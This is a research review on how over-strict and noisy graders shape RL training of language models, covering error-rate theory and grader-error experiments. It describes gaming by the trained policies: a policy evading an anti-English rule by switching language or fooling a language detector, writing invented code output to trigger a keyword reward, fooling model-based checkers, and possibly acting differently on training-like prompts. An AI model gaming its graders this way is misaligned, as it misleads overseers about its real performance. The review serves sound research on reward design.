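Most theory about faulty graders assumes that errors are random. Let $r^*$ be the reward a submission deserves, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and let $r$ be the reward the grader gives. Write $f^+$ for the false-positive rate and $f^-$ for the false-negative rate. On average, a correct submission gets $1 - f^-$ and a wrong one gets $f^+$. A single formula covers both:

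$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f^+ + (1 - f^+ - f^-)\,r^*$$

This is a straight line in $r^*$ with slope

$$J = 1 - f^+ - f^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is also the pass rate of correct work minus the pass rate of wrong work. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant $f^+$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar r] = J\,(r_i^* - \bar r^*)$$

Averaged over the grader's errors, each rollout's advantage is therefore $J$ times what an error-free grader would give it. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies this by another positive factor, which affects the speed of learning but not its direction.

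Suppose a grader wrongly fails 30% of correct submissions and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones. Correct work earns 0.7 on average and incorrect work 0.1, so the difference, $J$, is 0.6 and learning continues, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader. At $J = 0$, the rewards carry no information about correctness. If a grader passes 40% of correct submissions and 50% of incorrect ones, $J$ is −0.1 and training makes the policy worse.

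Rad and colleagues summarize the case where $J$ is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors delay the outcome without changing it. That would be reassuring about strict graders, because a grader that never passes wrong work has $J = 1 - f^-$, which can't be negative and reaches zero only if the grader fails everything. Learning would reverse direction only if the grader also produced false positives. Even the model-written test for Caddy described earlier, which often made both kinds of error, has a $J$ of about 0.15.

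### Why J does not describe an over-strict grader

The formula for $J$ requires that the grader's errors depend only on whether a submission is correct. An over-strict grader violates this because its errors also depend on which correct approach the submission takes. In the CSV example, $J$ is 1/6, so the random-error model gives both correct styles an average reward of 1/6, but the actual rewards are 1 for the author's style and 0 for the alternative.

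Measured before training, $J$ correctly predicts the initial growth in true success under the replicator equation, $0.24 \times 1/6 = 0.04$, but underestimates later growth. A grader that randomly failed 83% of correct work would get the policy to only 68% true success at $t = 2.2$ and 76% at $t = 4.4$. The over-strict grader gets it to 78% and 96%, because the policy moves to solutions that the grader accepts. $J$ also doesn't capture the displacement of the alternative style.

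To get the right rate at each moment, someone would have to recalculate $J$ throughout training, which requires already knowing how the mix of solutions is changing. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out that random errors occur at a constant rate during training, while systematic errors can become more or less frequent as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. In the table above, the false-negative rate falls from 83% to 6% without any change to the grader. Someone who measured it only at the end might conclude that the grader had rejected few correct solutions throughout training.

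Collecting more rollouts helps average out random grading errors, but not the consistent errors of an over-strict grader. If the grader failed correct work at random, the alternative style would still pass one time in six, more often than wrong solutions, so its average reward over many groups would be higher than theirs. Going from eight rollouts per group to sixteen cuts the share of uniform groups from 43% to 19%, but the over-strict grader still fails the alternative style every time.

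In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured grading errors in groups of eight answers, which a small model produced for each of 24,998 maths problems. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula for clustered samples, eight answers with that correlation carry about as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered strongly for fractions and square roots and hardly at all for answers with units. But part of the correlation may reflect that some problems are harder than others, which Xin didn't separate out. A maths grader also checks a much narrower range of work than a test suite for an agent.

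Averaging $J$ over tasks also hides how much it varies between them. The suites that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for SWEPATCHTEST have an average $J$ of roughly 0.39, but many of them were probably broken, with a $J$ of zero, and others were close to fair. The policy would learn nothing from some tasks and learn almost normally from others, rather than learning at 39% of full speed from all of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* makes the same objection to averages in its discussion of tests that are too lenient.

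Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a comparable theory for errors that depend on the response and that a policy can exploit. The two-style example is far from such a theory, but it shows that the result can't be predicted from an error rate alone.

### Discarding uniform groups

Many training systems already drop groups that provide no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized doing this through dynamic sampling. The system generates more groups than it needs and discards those in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, continuing until each update has a full batch of groups that contain both passes and failures.

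The discarded rollouts still cost money. If every task in a batch were like the CSV example, filling 512 places would take about 899 groups with the strict grader and 521 with the fair one. With the strict grader, the system would discard roughly 3,100 rollouts per update. At a pass rate of 1%, it would have to generate about 13 groups for each one it kept. If the grader is so broken that it gives every rollout the same score, more sampling won't produce an informative group.

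A system can also sample one rollout at a time and stop when it has at least one pass and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts as

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

That comes to about 10 with the strict grader and 3 with the fair one.

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling needn't slow training much, because the longest rollouts largely determine generation time, and reports reaching the same performance faster with dynamic sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* responds that such comparisons usually count only the updates, although the number of sampling steps is normally several times higher. To reach the same accuracy in Koyluoglu's maths experiments, DAPO generated about twice as many rollouts as a method that predicts beforehand which problems will give mixed results. Prediction saves computation, but it would also give the policy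 less practice on the CSV task, because the strict grader makes rewards on that task vary less.

Dropping uniform groups also changes the updates that remain. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, show that it multiplies the average penalty on a failed rollout by

$$\frac{1}{1 - (1-p)^{G-1}}$$

because the average no longer includes the zeros from groups where everything failed. At a pass rate of 0.1 with groups of eight, the factor is 1.92, while the average reward for a pass hardly changes. Gan and colleagues treat the failed rollouts as incorrect. In the CSV example, five-ninths of them are correct, so dynamic sampling nearly doubles the average penalty on correct work. Their remedy is to double the advantage of passes on tasks where fewer than half the rollouts pass. With the strict grader, that would speed up the move to the author's style.

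Nie and colleagues instead give every pass +1 and every failure −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. With groups of four, this raised a model's average accuracy on school maths problems to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a method that, like GRPO, subtracts the group average. But when all eight rollouts fail, the policy gets eight penalties instead of none, and in the CSV example an average of 4.4 of them would fall on correct solutions.

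These methods all treat a low pass rate as a sign that the task is hard. This policy solves the CSV task 60% of the time, but the strict grader makes it look like a task the policy can barely do.

### What the simple model leaves out

The two-style example covers a single task, uses only pass-or-fail grades, and ignores the penalty that many training systems include for moving away from the starting model. The usual objective, as Xu and colleagues write it, is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of distance from the starting model. The best policy under that objective multiplies each solution's starting probability by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

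With $\beta = 0.5$, training under the strict grader leaves a policy whose solutions are 45% in the author's style, 31% correct alternatives and 24% wrong. True success is 76%, compared with 92% under the fair grader. The penalty preserves some of the alternative solutions, but it also makes a gap that would otherwise be temporary permanent. More training would not close it, because the policy is already at its optimum.

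Partial credit softens the effect. Suppose the alternative style passes three-quarters of the tests and wrong solutions pass one-quarter. With the reward that Shen and colleagues use, which adds a 0.2 bonus for a full pass, the average reward at the start is 0.595. The alternative style earns 0.75, so it becomes more common at first and starts to decline only when the average exceeds 0.75. Partial credit wouldn't help with a grader like the invented one, whose single test stops at the first error.

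The most important assumption for style is that training on one task is independent of the others. A real policy uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on one task can change its behaviour on others. Whether the author's style spreads depends on whether different graders push the policy in the same direction.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, each grader accepts only one of two folder names and pushes the policy toward that name with equal force. If the graders' choices were independent coin flips, most of the pushes would cancel, and one folder would typically lead the other by about 32 tasks. If a single model wrote all the graders and chose the same folder 60% of the time, that folder would lead by 200. A mild preference, too weak to notice in any one grader, could therefore become a consistent training signal, and the policy might then save files in that folder even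 for users who never asked for it.

The pressure would be weaker if the policy learned to recognize tasks that call for the habit. The same model often writes both the instructions and the graders in a training set, so the wording of the instructions might identify these tasks. The policy could then use the author's style on prompts that look like training tasks and behave as before elsewhere.

There is little direct evidence that graders written by the same model share arbitrary preferences. GPT-6-astra made much the same mistake about Matplotlib's `mpl_toolkits` folder in two separate graders, but both were for the same bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* offers a looser parallel. It compared which tasks' tests let wrong programs through for different model families, and the results for each task correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between families. If models from different developers make such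 similar mistakes when they write solutions, graders written by a single model could plausibly share habits too, and switching to another developer's model might not remove all of them.

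## Training experiments with false negatives inserted on purpose

In the two-style calculation, a policy moves to whatever solutions a strict grader accepts, but learns more slowly than it would from a fair grader. To test predictions like this, researchers take an accurate grader, make it reject some correct answers, and train a policy on its verdicts. They keep the accurate version to measure how often the policy's answers are correct.

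### Rejecting a formatting marker

Egashira and colleagues came closest to testing an over-strict grader. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 from Reasoning Gym, a library of generated problems. The models had to reason step by step and put their final answer in a box, where a program could check it. Training ran for 500 steps, each with four rollouts for each of 64 questions (256 in total), and no question appeared twice. With the accurate grader, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to about 90%.

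They then changed the grader to reject any correct answer containing the marker that opens a displayed equation in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Models trained with the accurate grader used this marker more than any other formatting pattern. In another version, the grader did the opposite and rejected correct answers that lacked the marker. For comparison, they also rejected correct answers at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training, with 16 attempts at each:

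| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |

Banning the marker delayed learning but hardly changed the final score. The policy first stopped using the marker, and after that the grader's verdicts were accurate. A policy can't learn to avoid random rejections, which is probably why randomly rejecting half of OLMo's correct answers lowered its score by 13.5 points, while the ban lowered it by only 0.5. This fits the earlier calculation, where a policy recovered faster from an over-strict grader than from random errors at the same initial rate.

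Egashira and colleagues describe all of these results as delays. That seems too mild for OLMo, which scored almost 9 points lower when the grader required the marker than it did with the accurate grader. This may be because OLMo seldom used the marker at first and so earned few early rewards. More training might have closed the gap, but these runs can't show whether it would have. The learning rate also shrank towards the end of each run, so a policy that started learning late had less chance to catch up.

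The researchers found the same pattern of delay with two other training algorithms, with an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and with the larger OLMo3-32B. The gaps were wider for the 32B model, which they had the resources to train for only 250 steps.

### Rejecting English

In a more extreme experiment, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. A response earned a reward only if it contained the right number and a program called langdetect did not identify it as English. The questions were in English and the models almost always answered in English, so the false-negative rate began close to 100%.

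Both models learned to evade the rule. Qwen answered in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English words but repeated them in a way that made the language detector misclassify the text. The false-negative rate then fell quickly and accuracy improved. The delay was longer than with the formatting rule because the models had to evade the language check before they could earn useful rewards for arithmetic.

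Both models learned only from rewards, with no explanation of why the grader rejected their work. A few early rollouts must therefore have passed by chance, because a group in which every rollout fails gives no training signal. Training then made whatever those rollouts had in common more likely. Qwen, whose developer is Chinese, could probably write Chinese easily, while the easiest way for OLMo to pass was to exploit a flaw in the detector. A strict grader can thus reinforce any habit that gets correct work accepted, not just the style its author intended, and two policies may learn different habits from the same rule.

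The accuracy scores don't reflect this change in behaviour, because the accurate grader checks only the number in the box and counts a Chinese answer to an English question as fully correct. By that measure, training was slow and then recovered, but someone who asked in English and can't read Chinese would say the model had become worse. Similarly, a policy that learned to save every report in an odd folder would lose no points on a test that searched all folders. So a final score close to the clean one doesn't show that a strict grader did no harm.

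A policy cannot learn to avoid every grader error. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. Such a grader is broken in that domain rather than over-strict.

Inserted false positives did far more damage than inserted false negatives. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", Qwen learned to write code with invented output, and its score fell to 0.6%. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", Qwen's score plateaued at 64.3%.

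The two kinds of error can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" rule with the ban on English and let the ban take priority. Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly", but OLMo collapsed completely.

### Experiments with random errors

Most other experiments of this kind insert errors at random. Random errors are less like those of an over-strict grader, but these experiments cover programming and harder maths, and they show how much a policy can learn when many verdicts are wrong.

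Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for about 10,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They decided independently for each program whether to reverse its verdict. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths and reversed the verdicts on either all of a question's answers or none of them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried both approaches with Qwen3 8B on MBPP's short Python problems.

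| Experiment | Inserted errors | Score with errors | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Python | 70% of correct programs fail | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Rad and colleagues, Python | 70% of wrong programs pass | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Lv and colleagues, maths | All verdicts reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Plesner and colleagues, short Python problems | All verdicts reversed in 20% of groups | 88.4 | 89.0 |
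| Plesner and colleagues, short Python problems | Verdicts reversed on 10% of individual rollouts | 86.4 | 90.0 |

The percentage scores aren't comparable between papers. Rad and colleagues report the share of problems solved on the first attempt. Lv and colleagues report the highest scores reached on the MATH-500 test during training. Plesner and colleagues report roughly the share of unit tests passed. In the fourth row, this is averaged over two late checkpoints, and in the fifth it comes from the best checkpoint.

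The first two rows most directly compare false negatives with false positives. Both graders have a $J$ of 0.3, so in the simplest theory they are equally informative. The model started at about 12.8%. Accurate grading added 8 points, grading with only false negatives added 3.2, and grading with only false positives added 1.8. Part of the difference may be because passes are rare when the grader rejects most correct programs, and GRPO gives a rare pass a large advantage.

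False negatives may not stay less harmful than false positives, though. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that once a policy is nearly always right, its remaining mistakes disappear more slowly if the grader still produces false negatives. These runs don't test that prediction, because the policy was still failing more than four problems in five when they ended.

Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, and their policy still improved from 5% to 72%. In another experiment, they stopped checking answers and rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to", and the same model briefly reached 70.2%. Most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on accurate grading, so this set-up is a poor way to measure how much harm grading errors do. Tolerance of reversed verdicts also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30%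 of questions had reversed verdicts.

Plesner and colleagues repeated their main experiment with several random seeds. Reversing 20% of groups cost 0.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30% the score was 87.0, at 40% it was 80.6, and at 50% it fell to 35.5. Their explanation is simple. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, which is the earlier factor $J$ with both error rates equal to $p$. At 20%, the policy gets four correct lessons for each reversed one, and on average the update still points the right way. (The formula leaves out a fixed penalty for responses without a code block, which the errors didn't affect.)

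Errors on individual rollouts seem to be worse. Reversing the grades of 10% of rollouts lowered the score by 3.6 points, six times the loss from reversing 20% of whole groups, although the measurements differ and only two runs used individual errors. When errors go both ways, a wrong program can score higher than a correct one in the same group. Lv and colleagues considered only correct answers that fail, and assumed that errors on individual answers would only make rewards sparser and slow learning. But OLMo's 13.5-point loss with false negatives alone suggests that the harm can be more than a short delay.

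Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-negative and false-positive rates, but this experiment can't show which error matters more. A false negative marked every rollout in a group as failing, and a false positive marked every rollout as passing. Either way, all the rewards were equal, so the group gave no training signal about correctness. Swapping the two rates therefore makes almost no difference to training. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to put avoiding false positives first, but Plesner and colleagues say in the revised version that the experiment can't support a general preference.

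Maths graders can also reject answers because of their format. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. They trained several small models with false negatives that depended on the answer's format. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.4 without correction and 31.2 when the training algorithm compensated for an estimated false-negative rate. Uncorrected errors also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

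### Why the results seem to disagree

Some papers suggest that a policy can tolerate very inaccurate grading, while others report heavy losses. Much of this conflict comes from differences in the kind of error. A random error on one visit to a question may be absent on the next, and a policy can learn to avoid a banned marker. Neither is possible with a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi give the average loss across five maths benchmarks as 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 when all of them were. In this report's terms, a wrong key makes the grader broken, and it also rewards one particular mistake.

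"Rate, not fate" describes where a policy ends up if training continues indefinitely, but Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 updates and say they can't tell where the curves would end. A policy that learns at half speed will have a lower score at any given point in training, and researchers might disagree about whether to call that a delay or a loss.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems with inserted grading errors, varying the number of rollouts per question to test whether extra computation closes the gap in accuracy. The gap persisted even with much more computation. This is evidence against the idea that more computation alone can make up for bad grading, but the theory is about adding updates, whereas this experiment added rollouts per question.

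Training settings explain some of the larger drops in score. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, which can make a temporary gap permanent, as calculated earlier. They also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. Rad, Lv, Plesner and their colleagues all trained without a KL penalty, and their scores fell much less at moderate error rates.

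The results of Cai and colleagues and of Egashira and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile, because both groups inserted false negatives that depended on format. Egashira and colleagues say that the correction used by Cai and colleagues amounts to a change in the learning rate. If so, the uncorrected policy may have been learning too slowly to finish in the time available, which would make the two results compatible. The formats may also have differed in how easy they were to avoid. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

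### From sums to agent tasks

Egashira and colleagues used the same rule for every question, so their policy had 32,000 questions on which to learn one habit, such as leaving out a marker. A collection of model-written graders would contain many separate requirements, and learning that one task requires a key called `skipped_oversized` doesn't help with the next task. Only a requirement that many graders share, such as the folder name in the earlier example, would work like the rule against English. The policy also saw each question only once. If each question had required its own secret word, the policy could have passed only by luck, because training on other questions would not have revealed that word.

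The features were also unusually easy to change. A model can write an equation without a particular marker, and it will occasionally switch languages on its own. It is much less likely to guess an unstated function name such as `get_annotation`. The earlier archive task required four unstated choices at once. If a policy made each one independently 10% of the time, it would get all four right once in 10,000 attempts. Only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts would contain a pass, so for most practical purposes the grader would be useless for training.

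Math problems are also short, whereas an agent may run dozens of commands before it writes the file that the grader rejects. The same penalty then applies to all of those commands, and none of these experiments measures how this affects the useful ones. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found no training studies of graders for agent tasks. Egashira and colleagues name code generation as one of the next areas in which to test their results.

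The random-error studies resemble an over-strict grader even less. Plesner and colleagues draw new errors each time the policy returns to a problem, and they state that this doesn't model a grader with persistent blind spots.

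## Training experiments on graders' own false negatives

Real graders have many faults at once, and some affect only one task. To measure how these faults affect training, researchers train the same policy with the original grader and with a corrected one. They have done this for maths answers and code repair, but apparently not for graders known to be model-written.

### A second opinion on maths answers

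Xu and colleagues studied Prime Verifier, a widely used maths-grading program. People wrote its rules, so the study shows how false negatives affect training, not how models write tests.

To find the false negatives, the researchers had a small reasoning model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection four times. Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models rechecked these, and an answer counted as a false negative only if both marked it correct. About 87,000 answers, or 38.5% of the rejections, were false negatives by this test. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found one labeling mistake.

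The paper's abstract describes the 38% as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The false-negative rate is lower. Given about a million answers, Prime Verifier accepted at most about 774,000, so the rate is roughly 10% or more.

The most common cause of false negatives was answers that contained words, such as "odd" where the reference said "Any odd number of participants". Next came differences in formatting and notation, such as writing an interval as an inequality. Some cases are debatable, such as a category in which 1.3% counts as a match for 1.27%, which a careful teacher might not accept.

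Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to catch these false negatives. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The training system runs it only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, which adds about 6% overhead. TinyV can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so any errors it introduces are false positives. Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported.

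Xu and colleagues then trained two models with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions that had produced false negatives. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training:

| Model and grader | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | Olympiad Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
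| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

Both averages rose by almost 3 points, but most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, Qwen2.5-7B improved by an average of only 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 1.6, mainly because it gained 4.8 points, or four more correct answers, on the AMC contest questions.

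The test grading may hide some of the benefit of training with TinyV. Prime Verifier graded every test except HardVerify-Math, so a correct answer in a form it couldn't match still counted as wrong, and training with TinyV discouraged those forms less. On HardVerify-Math, the grading may instead overstate the benefit. A language model graded those answers, and TinyV was trained on language models' judgements, so the two may accept some of the same wrong answers.

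Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions with easy-to-check answers from another collection, DeepScaleR. It scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% after training on the hard-to-check questions with the faulty grader. Avoiding questions that a grader handles badly can therefore lower a model's score more than tolerating the grader's errors, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

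Later work found similar or smaller gains. According to Gupta and Joshi, a trained checker called xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Another system, which applied rules first and then a model, added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. Better checkers may help so little because policies can partly adapt to a strict one, as when a policy learned to add the answer box that Math-Verify looks for. Model-based checkers also bring a new risk that policies will learn to fool them, as one did with a checker that researchers had fine-tuned to check answers.

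### Removing over-strict tests from code-repair training

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published after Gupta and Joshi completed their survey, is the closest thing to a direct test of over-strict graders in agent training. It uses SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks taken from the history of GitHub projects, so human developers wrote the tests.

Two language models first examined each check in the tests that a fix had to pass. If either model thought a check might reject a correct fix, agents wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. A task counted as over-strict only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable, and 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were classified this way. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that the check required something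 the agent couldn't have known. Some of the 1,091 tasks were therefore probably misclassified.

Zhang and colleagues then built several training sets of 512 tasks each:

- **Original:** SWE-Gym tasks with their instructions and tests unchanged. The audit judged 142 of them over-strict.
- **Audited:** tasks that passed the audit, matched to the original set for difficulty. In 42 of them, the instruction had gained a missing requirement.
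- **Filtered:** the original set, but with the 77 tasks that the untrained model never solved replaced by tasks it sometimes solved.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO three times on each set, for 80 steps per run. These are the average percentages of benchmark tasks solved:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
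| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

The audited set beat the original by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Repeated runs on the same set often differed by a point or two, so three runs per set can't rule out chance on either benchmark alone. But averaged across the two benchmarks, each of the three audited runs improved more than every original run, which would happen one time in 20 if the sets were equally good.

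On 100 separate tasks, policies trained on the original and audited sets had similar scores for the first 40 steps. The policy trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the one trained on the audited set finished at 53.0%. The benchmark table uses the checkpoint from each run that scored best on those 100 tasks, so it leaves out most of this decline. In the experiments with inserted false negatives, policies mostly learned late and then caught up, whereas here the policy trained on the original set got worse with more training, at least within 80 steps.

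### Which strict tests changed the policy

In the original set, 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved had over-strict tests, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This might seem a good reason to drop every task that the model never solves, which many training systems already do because they assume such tasks are too hard.

A GRPO group in which every rollout fails doesn't change the policy. In training on the original set, the 57 over-strict tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of all groups. Among the groups that produced an update, they made up only 0.9%, while the 85 over-strict tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5%. Dropping the unsolved tasks saves computation but leaves almost all of the misleading updates in place, which may be why the filtered set did no better than the original on average.

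One of the sometimes-solved tasks asked for a warning that a feature of pandas, a data-analysis library, was being phased out. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the test required the exact sentence from the developers' fix. In one group, all eight rollouts added a warning. Two used the developers' sentence and passed, and four failed only because they worded it differently. The update therefore favoured that sentence over equally good alternatives. The policy may have known the sentence from pandas' public code, in which case training rewarded it for remembering.

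Another test required a second feature that the issue never mentioned. Of 40 training rollouts, 30 met the issue's requirements but received no reward, and the only one that was rewarded had gone beyond those requirements.

To estimate how often this happened, Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect checks from 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks and reran the tests on rollouts that had failed. Of these rollouts, 30% now passed. The newly passing rollouts appeared in 26 of the 49 groups that had produced an update on those tasks.

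Misleading updates may not explain the whole gain. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that the policy could learn from. Tasks that the untrained model had never solved supplied 6.9% of the audited set's useful groups and 2.6% of the original set's. The two sets shared only 314 of their 512 tasks, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of removing bad tests from that of adding better tasks.

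### Tightening some tests and discarding others

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked a much larger pool of code-repair tasks from three collections. For each of 17,861 tasks, a language model wrote some patches that were plausible but wrong and others that were correct but different from the reference patch, then ran them through the grader used in training. A wrong patch passed on 5,351 tasks (30.0%). The model classified 3,143 tasks (17.6%) as having tests that rejected correct alternatives.

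In one task with an over-strict test, a program's help text left out an option. The model's patch added the option, and the program printed the help text correctly. The patch failed because the test required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

Liu and colleagues tightened the tests for 4,909 tasks whose tests had accepted wrong patches, but they discarded tasks whose tests were over-strict. They also rewrote 1,233 issues to include requirements that the tests already enforced. They report no experiment with loosened tests.

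In their best-known result, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Very little of this can come from better graders, because the same model had already reached 62.0% after training on one of the collections with its issues and tests unchanged. The last 3 points also came with more tasks and some different training settings. Both trained models scored 38.3% on the first version of SWE-Bench Pro.

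Two controlled comparisons measured the effect of tightening tests. In the first, the policy trained on the same 4,889 tasks with either the original or the tightened tests. With the tightened tests, it scored 59.1% after 200 steps, higher than it scored with the original tests at any checkpoint up to step 350. This comparison concerns only false positives. In the second, Zhang and colleagues found no detectable benefit from tightening tests, but their new tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks.

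The second comparison used 7,500 accepted tasks and 7,500 control tasks, about 90% of which the model had rejected. The accepted tasks gave better results at all five checkpoints. But about half of all rejections were for tests that were too lenient and only about 30% for tests that were too strict, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of strictness. Cleaning up an ordinary collection would also probably help less, because it contains both good and faulty tasks, while this comparison set good tasks against mostly faulty ones. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run.

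Liu and colleagues also tested dropping tasks that the policy kept failing. The average score was 53.2% with this rule and 53.9% without it, a difference within the noise. As with Zhang and colleagues' filtered set, removing unsolved tasks didn't improve the policy.

Some of these tests may be model-written. Nearly half of the 7,500 accepted tasks come from a collection called Scale-SWE. *Arctic-SWE* describes Scale-SWE's tests as human-written in one passage but describes an agent that writes them in another. Even if an agent did write them, the training results don't separate these tasks from the others or strict tests from lenient ones.

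### Synthetic environments

*Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on all of a stronger model's attempts at synthetic terminal tasks with training only on those that passed the grader. On one set of tasks, dropping the failed attempts removed 28% of the data and barely changed the score, from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, it removed about half of the data and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. This suggests that rejected attempts are, on the whole, not worth imitating. It doesn't show how many of them were correct, or what would happen if only the correct ones were added back.

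*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes an experiment that trains a very small policy on either raw or verified versions of 500 generated websites. The training conditions vary the checking of whole environments and the frequency of rewards. None changes only the grader's strictness.

An experiment that replaced poor graders with better ones might mostly measure the effect of removing false positives. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) audits three pools of terminal environments, and in all three the most common fault was a grader that passes unsolved tasks. In the cleanest pool, 40.4% of environments had this fault and 35.8% had no fault. The remaining 23.8% had other faults, including graders that check something the instruction doesn't imply. The same grader can also produce both false positives and false negatives, so a general repair may change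 both.

### The missing experiment

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* comes closest to the design needed, although it concerns false positives. The researcher preregistered the experiment's main analyses, fixing them before collecting the data. A small coding model was trained on 250 short Python problems with either the original tests or a much larger set of extra tests. Each set of tests had five runs, with the same problems, random seeds and amount of training.

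The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on held-out problems, the policy trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Two other model families also showed no large difference.

Even this design doesn't fully isolate false positives. The extra tests contain over-strict checks, such as the unstated lower-case requirement described earlier. Switching to them may therefore have removed some false positives while adding false negatives. The held-out scores also come from the extra tests, so they have the same faults.

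No equivalent experiment for over-strict model-written graders appears to have been published, which is one of the main gaps in the evidence. Such an experiment would keep the tasks and instructions fixed and change only the graders' unjustified checks. Researchers would first run both versions of each grader on a varied pool of solutions to confirm that the corrected version accepts more correct work without accepting more wrong work. They would then train the same policy with each version and score the results with independent graders.

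Accuracy scores can miss changes in style, so the researchers would also have to record choices such as file names, output formats and code structure, including on tasks outside the training set. The experiment would also need more runs than usual. If results varied between runs as much as Zhang and colleagues saw on SWE-bench Verified, the researchers would need about eight runs with each version of the graders to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point difference.

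## Observed behaviour of models facing requirements they cannot infer

The behaviour of trained models is indirect evidence of what over-strict graders reward. Sometimes a model passes a test even though the task did not reveal what the test required.

### Passing from memory

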